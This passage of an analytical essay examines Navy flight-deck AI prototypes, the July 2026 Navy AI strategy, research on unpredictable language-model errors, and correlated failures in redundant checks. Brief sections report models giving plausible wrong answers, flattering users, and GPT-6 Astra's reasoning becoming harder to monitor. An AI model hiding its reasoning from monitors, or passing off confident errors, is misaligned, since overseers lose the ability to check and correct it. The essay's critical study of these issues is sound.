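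HRNet's median heading error was 0.7 degrees, so at least half its estimates missed the half-degree limit, yet the team counts 83 to 90 percent of them as within specification. The team may have applied a looser limit than it states. If so, OpenPifPaf's 94 and 95 percent were also easier to reach than the stated limit suggests.

Even if the results are taken at face value, about one in eighteen OpenPifPaf estimates was outside the limit, and the median doesn't show how far out the worst ones were. OpenPifPaf makes about fourteen estimates a second, so an isolated mistake would hardly matter. An aircraft hidden behind another for several minutes could be a bigger problem. The team had not yet added the software that follows an aircraft from one frame to the next. A real deck also has tractors, people and far more than two aircraft, often parked close together.

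The engineers also tested OpenPifPaf on the real Truman footage, but they did not report its errors in metres or degrees. A version trained only on artificial images did not produce consistent or usable results. One trained only on real images did, and one trained on both performed best, finding more key points with higher confidence scores. However, a confidence score is the network's own estimate, and it can be high for a wrong answer. The team concluded that PATRIOT meets its requirements when properly trained, but the evidence for this is strong only for two simulated aircraft on a simulated deck.

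In March 2023, PATRIOT won an internal Navy research award from a field of 81 projects, according to NAVAIR's *Lakehurst PATRIOT team wins NISE Outstanding Project Award*. The Navy does not appear to have published error figures from any later trial at sea.

### Reading side numbers at night

PATRIOT can show that a fighter is in a particular parking spot, but the handler also needs to know which fighter it is. Deck crews read the number on the aircraft's side and report it, and they sometimes get it wrong in poor visibility or when they are overloaded. NOCTRNAL, another Lakehurst project, is meant to read the number for them.

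*NAWCAD Lakehurst Works to Improve Flight Deck Safety with NOCTRNAL Research* (Naval Aviation News, 2024) lists NOCTRNAL's three parts: a model that finds aircraft in the image, a camera that can turn and zoom, and character recognition software that reads the aircraft's number. Optical and thermal sensors help at night and in bad weather. Todd Morehouse, who leads the project, said the idea of automating deck tracking came from the fleet.

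Morehouse's team is testing NOCTRNAL on simulated and real aircraft. When asked how often it fails in The War Zone's *Using AI To Read Aircraft Identification Numbers On Navy Carrier Decks*, Morehouse said only that the team was still learning how it performs in different conditions. The team would not give a schedule for testing or fielding, for security reasons.

NOCTRNAL would be most useful at night and in bad weather, when sailors are also least able to notice its mistakes. By day, anyone nearby can compare the number on the screen with the one on the aircraft, but in the dark somebody might have to walk over with a torch to check.

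The Navy could later use the same software for riskier jobs, such as reading an aircraft's weight before launch. A sailor holds up a board showing the weight, the pilot confirms it, and the catapult officer uses it to set the catapult. Morehouse told The War Zone that automating this step was not part of the project but could be considered in future research. A misread weight could lead to a wrong catapult setting, which is more serious than the parking confusion a misread side number would usually cause.

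The Navy also plans to fly more uncrewed aircraft from carriers, starting with the MQ-25 tanker. The War Zone suggests that PATRIOT and NOCTRNAL could help such aircraft move around the deck, although Morehouse said this was beyond the scope of the current work. At present, if the board shows an aircraft in the wrong position, it misleads a handler, who can still check where the aircraft is. If an uncrewed aircraft steered by the board, the same error could cause a collision.

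A third prototype, PETA, would help an operator decide whether a helicopter landing on a ship is inside the area where a machine on deck can secure it. *Pose Estimation and Tracking for ASIST* (2023) explains that the manufacturer of the landing system first planned to track helicopters by infrared beacons. The Navy engineers regarded beacons as robust, but modifying and recertifying every helicopter was not feasible. PETA needs only cameras and software.

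The engineers who set the size of the landing area said a system like PETA would let them enlarge it, which would make the work easier for pilots and operators. A larger area would also make the system harder to do without, because operators would have to judge helicopters over that whole area if the system failed.

### AI already with the fleet

By February 2026 the Navy was piloting AI tools for forecasting maintenance, supporting decisions, monitoring activity at sea and linking sensors to weapons, according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), a report from a naval conference. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, complained in his *Fighting Instructions*, a guidance document for the service, that treating AI as experimental had limited its value and slowed its adoption.

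ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* describes a maintenance tool that predicts when a part will fail, so that a ship might carry one spare instead of fifteen. The prediction depends on what sensors and sailors record. Inspectors missed the loose pin in the Truman's arresting gear, so a model trained on their maintenance logs would probably have found no sign of it.

AI has gone further in Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters from which commanders direct naval operations. Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner said AI products there were already generating possible courses of action, gathering data for analysts and exchanging data between machines to run fast automated sequences, according to ExecutiveBiz. In April 2026 another admiral, Mike Vernazza, still spoke of a "powerful human-machine team" as something the Navy would create (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime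 Operations Centers, admiral says*). Both accounts can be true if the tools exist but do not yet do everything Vernazza described.

These headquarters can affect a flight deck indirectly. If staff choose a course of action that calls for more sorties, the deck crew has to launch them. A tool that produces plans faster could also leave ships less time to learn them, which was already a problem for the Gettysburg's watch team.

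The next perception system planned for the escorts detects ships rather than aircraft. In late October 2026, Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reported a plan to install it on five destroyers of the type that commonly protects carriers. Detecting vessels is a narrow task, and a lookout can often check the result with binoculars. But an alert alone would probably not have prevented the Truman's collision near the Suez Canal, because the main problem was on the bridge.

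The carrier Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego in late September 2026 with an uncrewed vessel in its group. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* identifies it as a Seahawk, 42 metres long and 145 tons, designed to operate over long distances for months. The Roosevelt's sailors had operated the Seahawk in an exercise near Hawaii earlier that year, which gave them some time to learn its behaviour before the deployment, as crews do with other ships during workup.

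### The July 2026 strategy

On 14 July 2026 the Navy announced its *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers the Marine Corps. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, signed it. The Navy had expected to publish it in autumn 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025).

The seven-page plan goes well beyond narrow perception. Large language models and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) would run on warships and with Marine units, even when an enemy has cut their communications. Sailors and Marines would build their own apps on these models, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. An "AI War Council" would choose priorities and approve wartime changes to the rules in advance. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy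 CTO* reports that the Navy intends to set up the council and start deploying generative AI aboard ships by the end of 2026. The Navy also wants at least five useful AI capabilities in place by then, according to MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*.

The strategy's main measure of success is "mean time to effect", the average time from capturing new data to a military response or change based on it. The data passes through five stages: ships and weapons record it, networks move it, software sets its security classification, engineers analyse it, and crews receive an update or a new tactic. The results then go back into the first stage.

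John Phelan, then Navy secretary, said at the same conference in February that the Navy was deploying a data collection kit called DECK so that ships could gather data for retraining AI models during operations, FedTech reported.

To argue for speed, Cao writes in his foreword that naval forces defeated hundreds of Iranian and allied drones and missiles this year and had to adapt unusually fast, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*. The strategy adds that in a long war with many rounds of learning, the side that adapts faster will win. Stuart Wagner, the department's chief data and AI officer in 2025, told Breaking Defense that ships and aircraft already collect huge amounts of sensor data, but the Navy cannot turn it into new tactics or software fast enough.

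The Gettysburg shootdown supports some of this, because a faster way to turn sailors' reports of the IFF fault into corrected software might have fixed it in time. Slow adaptation also leads to deaths, even if they are harder to count than the harm from a bad update.

Speed is an incomplete measure because a team can shorten the time to effect either by improving its work or by skipping a test. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO that officials also judge investments by cost and operational effectiveness. Whether those measures catch bad changes depends on how soon a crew notices a problem. A pilot knows within seconds whether a change to the landing software helped, but a crew that labels a distant contact harmless and sails on may never learn whether the label was right.

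The Navy also wants to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Someone who accepts the risk of a new AI tool may expose the whole ship to it. The flight-deck rule that lets the most junior sailor halt operations also delegates a safety decision, but a mistaken halt is nearly always safer than a mistaken decision to continue.

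### "Imperfect alignment"

The most contested sentence in the strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means that a system reliably does what its makers and users intend. The Decoder interprets the word in this sense and says the Navy took the judgement from the Defense Department's broader AI strategy.

The sentence could also mean that offices should go ahead before they all agree, since it appears in a passage about a "wartime approach" to risk assessments and organizational hurdles. On either reading, the Navy would accept less checking before it deploys a system. The judgement also fits the pace set elsewhere in the Pentagon. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become "AI-first". The memorandum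 also sets a standing requirement, called "AI Model Parity", that the department be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

Taking more risk to move faster makes most sense where delay is dangerous. A ship under missile attack cannot wait for perfect software. On a flight deck, a handler who doubts a parking plan can often delay a launch, which usually means only a late or cancelled flight. Published accounts of the strategy do not describe separate thresholds for the two cases.

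Some of the doubts come from people who want AI on ships. Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, published two weeks after the Navy's announcement, is written from the viewpoint of a destroyer's executive officer (XO), the second-in-command. Babick wants AI to analyze maintenance records, summarize logs and find emergency procedures quickly. But he asks whether sailors will trust it enough to use it while still thinking for themselves, and what happens if the crew has not trained to fight without it.

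He insists that the software run on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail and an enemy may jam them. The Navy's strategy also calls for models that work without communications. His demand for transparency is harder to meet. If a tool marks a repair as urgent, he wants sailors to see which past pattern led to the warning and the model's confidence level.

In Babick's example, an executive officer might use AI to avoid reading two hundred pages of logs, but cannot tell what the summary left out without access to the entries behind it. A fluent summary that omits a fault looks complete, whereas the gaps in ZOG, the Carl Vinson's old information system, were easy to notice.

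### General-purpose models and the flight deck

Elsewhere in the US military, general-purpose models are already used close to combat decisions. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, reached 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. Its uses range from office tasks to military planning. The US military also reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude to analyse targets and plan strikes in the war against Iran.

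Public accounts of the Navy's projects don't describe any use of a general-purpose model in flight-deck decisions. PATRIOT and NOCTRNAL report positions and numbers and leave the decisions to the handler. Published descriptions of the July strategy mention warships but not flight decks. The Navy keeps some of this work secret, as NOCTRNAL's team did with its schedule, so an unannounced trial could be under way.

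A language model could also come into use on the flight deck without a formal project. Sailors are supposed to build their own apps on the models aboard, and a handler's crew could build one to help plan the next day's aircraft parking and use it before anyone had tested it for that job.

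## Why users struggle to predict a general-purpose model's errors

If a handler's crew built a parking planner on a language model, the crew would have to learn when to trust its plans. Crews have learned to trust many machines they could not explain, so the lack of an explanation is only part of the difficulty. "Opaque" can mean any of three gaps in a user's knowledge, and some matter more at sea than others.

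### Three kinds of opacity

Users may lack an explanation of how the machine turned its input into its output. They may also lack a forecast of the conditions in which it tends to go wrong, or a signal they can notice at the moment it does.

Most sailors have always used their equipment without much explanation of how it works. A pilot using Precision Landing Mode doesn't need to know how the flight computer moves the wing surfaces, because a bad correction is obvious almost at once. The arresting gear crew can predict what each wrong setting will do to an aircraft.

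Errors are dangerous when operators can't anticipate them or can't tell when they happen. Several sailors on the Gettysburg knew that its IFF often failed, but nothing on the screens showed when it did. The Patriot operators of 2003 had little knowledge of when their system was likely to fail and little indication when it did.

A language model's users get no explanation of how it works, but the same is true of many familiar tools. The harder problem is that users predict its errors poorly, and those errors often occur without warning.

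### Guessing from what a model gets right

Carrier crews learn a machine by watching it work and applying what they saw to the next case. This also works with people. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so one good answer is evidence about many others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated in the same way, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people draw strong conclusions, often too strong, when an AI system fails a task that is easy for humans or succeeds at one that is hard.

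Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this kind of guessing in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions covered subjects from law to logic puzzles and came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

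For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's mind about whether it could answer the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and then used it to predict how people would revise their guesses. People's guesses were fairly predictable, but they did not match what the models could do. Seeing Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity made participants more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong. It also correctly tracked one player through a series of position swaps in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle about another player.

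A stronger model can therefore perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second can answer more questions correctly. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all calculus problems, and end up with more wrong answers than a user who gave the weaker model only arithmetic.

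The researchers scored each answer as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99. The scores below are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

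| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models tested when mistakes had minor consequences and the worst when they had very serious ones, at the 99 percent threshold. But the gap at that threshold is small, and the calculation uses BERT's estimates of people's beliefs rather than answers people gave about each model. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 lost its advantage when mistakes were very serious, but weaker evidence that it was worse than the other models. All these models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as people got to know the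 technology.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

A crew could also judge a model by how hard each question looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They gave the models five kinds of task, including sums, anagrams, science questions and practical jobs such as changing times in a schedule. Each came in 15 natural phrasings, and a survey of people's expectations helped them rate every question's difficulty from 0 to 100.

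The models made more mistakes as questions got harder, so difficulty was a useful guide on average. But they also failed some very easy questions, so there was almost no difficulty level below which a user could stop checking. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. In the other areas, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard questions.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes, but how hard people find a question is still a weak guide to whether a model will get it wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam and compared the results with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. When models had to answer with little or no reasoning, the students' error rates explained 27 percent of the variation in how often models got each question right. When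 the models could reason at length, they explained only 18 percent.

Long reasoning raised scores greatly, with Gemini 3 Pro reaching 99.4 percent, but it also introduced a few new errors on easier questions. On the 204 questions that fewer than 60 percent of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B went from right to wrong on 11 when it reasoned at length, and GPT-OSS-120B on four. Two models with similar scores can also have quite different strengths. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 mainly on the questions students found easy and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mainly on the hard ones, so a crew that had learned where to expect the older model's errors would have had to learn again.

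Other tests have found simple tasks that strong models fail. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind team changed famous puzzles to make the answers trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail the easy versions, partly because they had memorized the originals. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models doing word puzzles missed "data" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time, although people found both words easy.

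The DeepMind result is more worrying for a ship because a handler's problem often resembles a standard one except for a single detail, such as a broken elevator or an aircraft that cannot fold its wings. If a model solves the standard problem instead, the plan will look sensible to anyone who has forgotten that detail.

Some evidence suggests that models tend to struggle with questions people find hard, which would make their errors easier to predict. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), small changes to everyday reasoning questions caused errors in both people and models. The model that most resembled people, gemma-4-12b, had trouble with the same categories of question (a correlation of 0.89). It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicting the results of scientific experiments did better on questions that human experts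 had rated easier and more feasible. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own confidence did.

Users can forecast a model's errors to some extent, especially if they know the subject. A chief with twenty years on deck may be good at spotting which questions about parking aircraft are hard. But an expert's difficulty ratings can improve forecasts on average without identifying individual mistakes, and a deck crew has to worry about a single wrong answer to a question that seemed easy.

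### Asking the same question twice

An arresting engine at a given setting should behave much the same from one landing to the next. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its answer can change when the wording does. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails when a user types "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =".

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how far this persists in newer systems. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents on two benchmarks. One has 165 general tasks that involve searching the web and handling files, and the other has 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded every task five ways, made some of the tools fail, and changed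 the format of the data.

Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A model scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, because a user can plan around either result. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. All the models had low consistency by this measure, and the latest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

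Most models still performed well when tools broke or formats changed. Rewording requests caused more problems, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. This is a problem on a ship, where a tired sailor and a fresh one will rarely phrase a request the same way. The two benchmarks are narrow, and neither closely resembles flight deck work. Each was also run with only one software setup, so another might give different results.

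*Beyond accuracy* found the same kind of problem in a separate test, which ran twelve models three times each on automating medical assessments. Several made no errors in the runs they finished but failed entirely on one or more others, so a single trial could have ranked them among the best. Carrier crews like to see a new method demonstrated in the field before they adopt it, but one successful demonstration of a language model is weak evidence even about its next attempt on the same ship.

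### Wrong answers that read well

Experienced sailors often catch trouble on the ship's communication circuits because something sounds wrong. A language model's wrong answer often gives users no such cue, because its sentences are well formed and its tone is the same as a right answer's.

Zhou and colleagues sorted models' responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. A response was avoidant if the model declined or produced something that was not an answer. Early models often avoided questions. Later models, which developers had trained with human feedback to be more helpful, answered nearly everything. They gave plausible but wrong answers to some questions that the early models would have avoided. Avoidance also did not rise in step with difficulty, so the models did not avoid the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

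In a second study, volunteers judged whether the models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognized as hard. Their judgments were fairly reliable only for easy sums and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which anyone can check quickly. Most of the volunteers were not experts, and the study did not include models that reason at length or use outside tools. A handler would judge answers about parking aircraft better than a volunteer would, but perhaps not a summary of two hundred pages of maintenance logs.

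*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which examined several language models over three rounds of human evaluation, found that errors went unnoticed partly because the wording was plausible and partly because checking took effort. On a flight deck, the effort of checking could be the larger cause. A sailor can check a parked aircraft's position by looking at it, so someone soon notices if the position is wrong. To check a model's summary of logs, someone has to read the logs that the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

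### Confidence scores

The most direct way to supply a missing signal is to have the model attach a confidence score to each answer. The score can help only if it has two separate properties.

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, the model is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and gives a confidence of 90 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The user knows that about ten answers are wrong but not which ones.

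Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A deck crew needs discrimination more because it has to decide about one answer at a time, while calibration is more useful to an officer deciding whether to adopt the tool.

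Confidence scores do contain some information. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them, and most were better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. Being better than chance is not enough for a landing, but the scores could still help a maintenance officer decide which entries to check first.

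Asking a model about itself in general terms is a poor way to predict its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' answers to abstract questions about their own tendencies, such as flattering the user, with their measured behaviour, and found an average correlation of 0.04. Predictions based only on how other models behaved reached 0.53. These tests concern tendencies more than correct answers, but they suggest that a crew would learn more from a log of a model's past behaviour than from asking it what it is bad at.

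A confidence score is the only one of the usual remedies that a sailor with seconds to decide could read in time. Software could also withhold any answer below a set confidence and leave the sailor to work without it. If the scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones, that filter would still let through some confident mistakes and block some good answers, and the crew would have to train for both.

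### Explanations and probes

Interpretability researchers try to show how a model reaches its output. One common kind of tool marks the parts of the input that mattered most, so a doctor could see, for example, which symptoms led to a suggested diagnosis.

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, argue that better explanations alone will not make people use such systems reliably. They cite experiments in which people given explanations still misjudged the model and often trusted it too much. They draw on Karl Weick's account of how people make sense of surprising events, in which people look for an explanation that is good enough to act on and then stop. A user who gets a plausible explanation of why the model chose a parking spot may therefore stop looking for a mistake.

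Some proposed designs use the principles of high-reliability organizations to make people look further. The software could show similar cases that led to a different answer, or ask each team member to review the model's suggestion alone before the team discusses it. These proposals have not been tested. They could suit a planning meeting the night before flight operations, but not decisions about an aircraft on final approach.

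Another approach is to forecast success or failure without an explanation. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model will succeed, before it has written any answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), such probes could predict success, but they got worse with longer reasoning, the mode that gives the best answers. The models' internal activity still tracked how hard people would find a question, but the models' own chance of failing became harder to read from it.

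Even so, a probe could work within seconds, since nobody has to understand it. It would serve as a warning light, which crews have plenty of experience with. But it would also be another learned component to test, and it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as a service usually do not give.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text looks like the most natural aid for predicting their errors, since a chief could read it as he would read the steps in a junior sailor's calculation.

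People are poor at interpreting a model's written reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which steps in 30 reasoning texts depended on which others, and scored 29 percent on average. Nobody did much better than the rest, and scientific education, familiarity with AI and long deliberation did not help. Readers seem to have built a sensible story from the text that did not match how the model's steps depended on earlier ones.

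The test measured how well people follow the links between steps, not how well they spot factual mistakes. A handler who reads "elevator two is available" and knows that it is broken can find the error without following the rest. Catching such mistakes is probably the best use of the text, but it works only if the model wrote down the mistaken fact.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. A crew, or a supplier that monitors a model on its behalf, therefore can't assume that the next model's written reasoning will be as informative as the current one's.

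Length is also a problem. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 at its highest setting averaged about 6,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer on the Korean exam questions. Reading that much would take many minutes. The text can help an investigator after an incident or an engineer ashore, but it is almost no use to a sailor who has seconds to decide.

### Keeping the model to tested uses

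The remaining option is to limit the model to tasks that somebody has tested, much as the arresting gear has settings only for known aircraft. The sailor then has a forecast of how the model will perform before having to decide anything. A rule such as "use it to find a procedure, never to change one" takes no time to apply.

The tested range of a language model is hard to define. An arresting engine's range can be written down as aircraft types and weights, but a language model's includes every way of phrasing a request and any other text it receives, such as yesterday's notes or a badly scanned manual. A list of permitted topics restricts neither the phrasing nor the other text. A fixed form would narrow the range much more, because the sailor would pick an aircraft and a parking spot from menus and the software would send the same wording every time.

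Testing for rare errors also takes many cases. If a model answers n test questions without a mistake, and the questions are a fair sample of real use, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. So 300 correct answers in a row are consistent with an error rate of one in a hundred. Showing that a model matches the rate of one serious error in a million that Rochlin and colleagues estimated for arresting gear settings would take about three million correct answers in a row. Their estimate was for a whole system with several cross-checks, so a single part need not be nearly as reliable, but an afternoon of successful trials is still weak evidence that errors are rare.

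An average error rate also does not show how severe the errors are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in AI agents in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Testers would have to search deliberately for the catastrophic ones, because a representative sample of ordinary requests may contain none.

How strict the limit should be depends on who acts on the answer. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The assistant is acceptable because a person reviews its work. On deck, that review offers less protection when time is short, because a sailor who has two seconds to approve a suggestion can hardly check it.

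The Navy's July 2026 strategy makes limits harder to keep because it invites sailors to build their own apps on the models aboard. A crew can learn little about one app from another's test results. A handler's crew that built a parking planner would have to write its own test questions, including difficult ones about broken elevators and crowded decks, and ask each one more than once.

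## Redundancy when the checks share an AI source

A crew that cannot predict when a model will be wrong can still check its answers against another source. Carriers already rely heavily on such checks. But a check catches a mistake only if the checker doesn't make it too, and two sailors who read the same AI output could easily make the same mistake.

### Three kinds of redundancy

Rochlin and colleagues saw three kinds of redundancy on the ships they studied. Technical redundancy is duplicate equipment, such as extra computers and radar antennas, and warships carry as much as they can. Supply redundancy is extra aircraft and spare parts, so that flying can continue after breakdowns or combat losses, but a fuller deck is more dangerous and harder to organize.

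Decision redundancy combines cross-checks, even on small decisions, with backups that keep a job going if the people who normally do it are lost or overloaded. Space at sea is tight, so the Navy cannot simply add sailors as backups. On the bridge, people normally work below their capacity so that they can absorb the work if somebody drops out. Elsewhere, the ship relies on people with other main jobs who know the task well enough to take it over. Control of fighter aircraft, for example, can pass from the carrier to an early-warning aircraft or to another ship in the group.

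AI could weaken redundancy in equipment, supplies and decisions. A spare computer that runs the same model as the first protects the ship from a hardware fault but not from the model's mistakes. A maintenance tool that lets a ship carry one spare part instead of fifteen makes the ship rely on a prediction instead of extra stock. Decision redundancy is the most vulnerable, because it depends on people having separate reasons for what they believe.

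### How the arresting gear crew catches mistakes

The arresting gear is the best example of decision redundancy. It involves four separate teams and about a dozen listeners, who know one another's jobs and so can recognize a wrong number at someone else's station.

On a heavy day of flying, a crew makes between 600 and 1,000 settings. The Enterprise had a clean record, and so did the newer Carl Vinson, which had made 70,000 arrested landings without a reportable incident of any kind that anyone aboard could recall.

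The researchers' estimate of one serious error per million settings is less certain than these counts because they based it on the judgment of experienced boatswains and chiefs, who thought that six or seven such errors had happened across the whole fleet in about twenty years. Crews did not have to report a wrong setting if someone corrected it in time, so there is no record of whether the cross-checks caught thousands of errors or very few.

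The Enterprise's million settings also came from only 250,000 landings. All four engines depend on one identification of the incoming aircraft, so the ship's record includes 250,000 tests of that step. By the same 3/n estimate that applies to a model's test questions, this record is consistent with wrong identifications causing the loss of as many as 12 aircraft per million landings.

The four teams work apart, so a careless team's mistake can normally affect only its own engine. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that a mistake could affect all four engines only if it came from the tower, where the ship had several other independent checks.

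### What independence is worth

Suppose the person who sets an engine and the person who checks the setting each make a mistake with probability p, where p is 1/1,000. This number is illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones. If the two mistakes are independent, the chance that both happen together is p², or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of their mistakes have a shared cause, such as a weight that both of them read from the same badly written board. Call this share β. Whenever the shared cause occurs, both people are wrong, which happens at a rate of β × p, or one in 10,000. They can still make separate mistakes at the same moment, but this adds less than one in a million. The full formula is:

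joint error rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The joint error rate is now about a hundred times higher, although each person is as careful as before. Engineers use this approach, called the beta-factor model, to estimate common-cause failures.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Setter and one checker both wrong | Setter and two checkers all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
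| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If two checkers each make an error one time in 1,000 and their errors are independent, adding the second makes the system a thousand times safer. If a tenth of their errors have a common cause, the second checker makes it only about ten times safer. Shared causes matter more when the checkers are careful. At this error rate, the rate at which both fail together doubles if just one error in every thousand has a shared cause.

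A typical deployment in the 1980s had 8,000 to 10,000 arrested landings. If each landing needed one such decision, a joint error rate of one in a million would produce about one uncaught mistake per hundred deployments, and a rate of one in 10,000 about one per deployment. Most of these mistakes would not destroy an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues note that a small error may only let the cable run out too far or damage the cable or the aircraft.

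### One wrong label at every station

NOCTRNAL, the prototype that reads side numbers, is meant for tracking aircraft on deck. A similar model could identify each arriving aircraft from a camera image and send the answer to every display the arresting gear crew uses, though the Navy has not announced any plan to let an AI model choose arresting gear settings.

A Growler looks very similar to a Super Hornet but can land at a higher weight. If a Growler approaches at dusk and the model labels it a Super Hornet, the software displays the Super Hornet setting in the tower, on the landing signal officer's platform and in all four engine compartments. Each team sets its engine to the number on its screen and reads it back, and the tower crew finds that all four readings match its own screen. A dozen experienced people are listening for a discrepancy and hear none, even though all four engines are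 set too light for the Growler.

The cross-checks still catch copying errors, because if one team enters the wrong number, the other stations will notice that it differs from theirs. But nobody is checking whether the label itself is correct. For mistakes in identifying the aircraft, β is close to 1 for everyone who relies on the display. If the model misidentifies one aircraft in 1,000, a deployment of 10,000 landings will have about ten wrong labels, and adding more listeners will not reduce that number.

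People in the tower can misidentify an aircraft too, and their error would also reach all four engines. But the tower's other checks use separate sources of information. An AI display could replace those sources one at a time, because reading a screen is quicker than asking somebody.

Several people could still catch the mistake. The pilot reports the aircraft's type by radio during the approach, the landing signal officer can see the aircraft, and someone in the tower may remember that a Growler was due next. But any of them would have to trust one piece of evidence over several screens that all show the same thing, with only seconds to act. On the Gettysburg, there was plenty of evidence that the jets were friendly, but the crew did not put it together in time.

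### Programs written apart that failed together

A possible solution is to give each station a different model. This resembles N-version programming, which software engineers developed in the 1970s. Several teams write separate programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The method depends on separately written programs failing independently.

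The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a small missile-defence program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

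Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed together.

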